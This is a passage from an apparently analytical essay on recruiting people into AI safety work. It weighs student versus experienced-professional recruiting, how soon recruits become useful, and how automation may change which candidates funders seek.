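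Student recruiting also misses the experienced people in shortest supply. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 professionals, averaging 15 years' experience, who called entering the field their most complicated career change. A course or grant that brought in one capable research manager could make room for several students whom groups have already recruited.

### How soon recruits become useful

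Kairos once worried that early-career recruits would arrive too late if advanced AI came soon, and considered redirecting its work. It is less worried now that it has shortened its estimate of the time to impact to five to nine months. At the 20% discount rate that CEA used, work that starts in two years keeps 64% of its value, while work that starts in seven months keeps 88%.

The new estimate may be too optimistic. It covers participants whom staff consider promising, and if staff judge promise partly by how quickly someone moves into the field, the fastest will be over-represented. Some participants also move quickly because they drop out of university or leave well-paid jobs, and a student with savings or a Harvard degree to return to can take that risk more easily.

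Recruiters disagree about whether there will still be useful work for newcomers. In the discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, one commenter guessed that half the people who start studying AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems at research, and would already put less effort into the earliest stages of recruiting. Another replied that people in the field have most of their impact outside research, such as by helping others understand the risks, and that able newcomers can use AI models to make up for inexperience. A third thought short timelines were mainly a reason not to recruit in secondary schools, because some university students do useful work within a year.

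MATS's interviewees expected automation to raise the standard for newcomers. Experienced engineers notice when an AI system has written badly designed code and correct it, while junior ones often accept it. The organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors for routine technical work and more people who can choose good research questions and direct AI systems. They said this in late 2025, and AI has advanced so quickly since then that the change may come sooner.

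In the campus example, a higher standard raises r if good research judgement is as concentrated at selective universities as mathematical talent is at MIT, but nobody has shown that it is. Automation has a clearer effect on whom to recruit within a university. A first-year undergraduate who plans to complete a doctorate may not start full-time research for eight years, while a doctoral student or an experienced engineer could start this year. A funder that expects AI to take over most research within a few years should look first for doctoral students and experienced engineers, including at universities whose undergraduates it would not have recruited.
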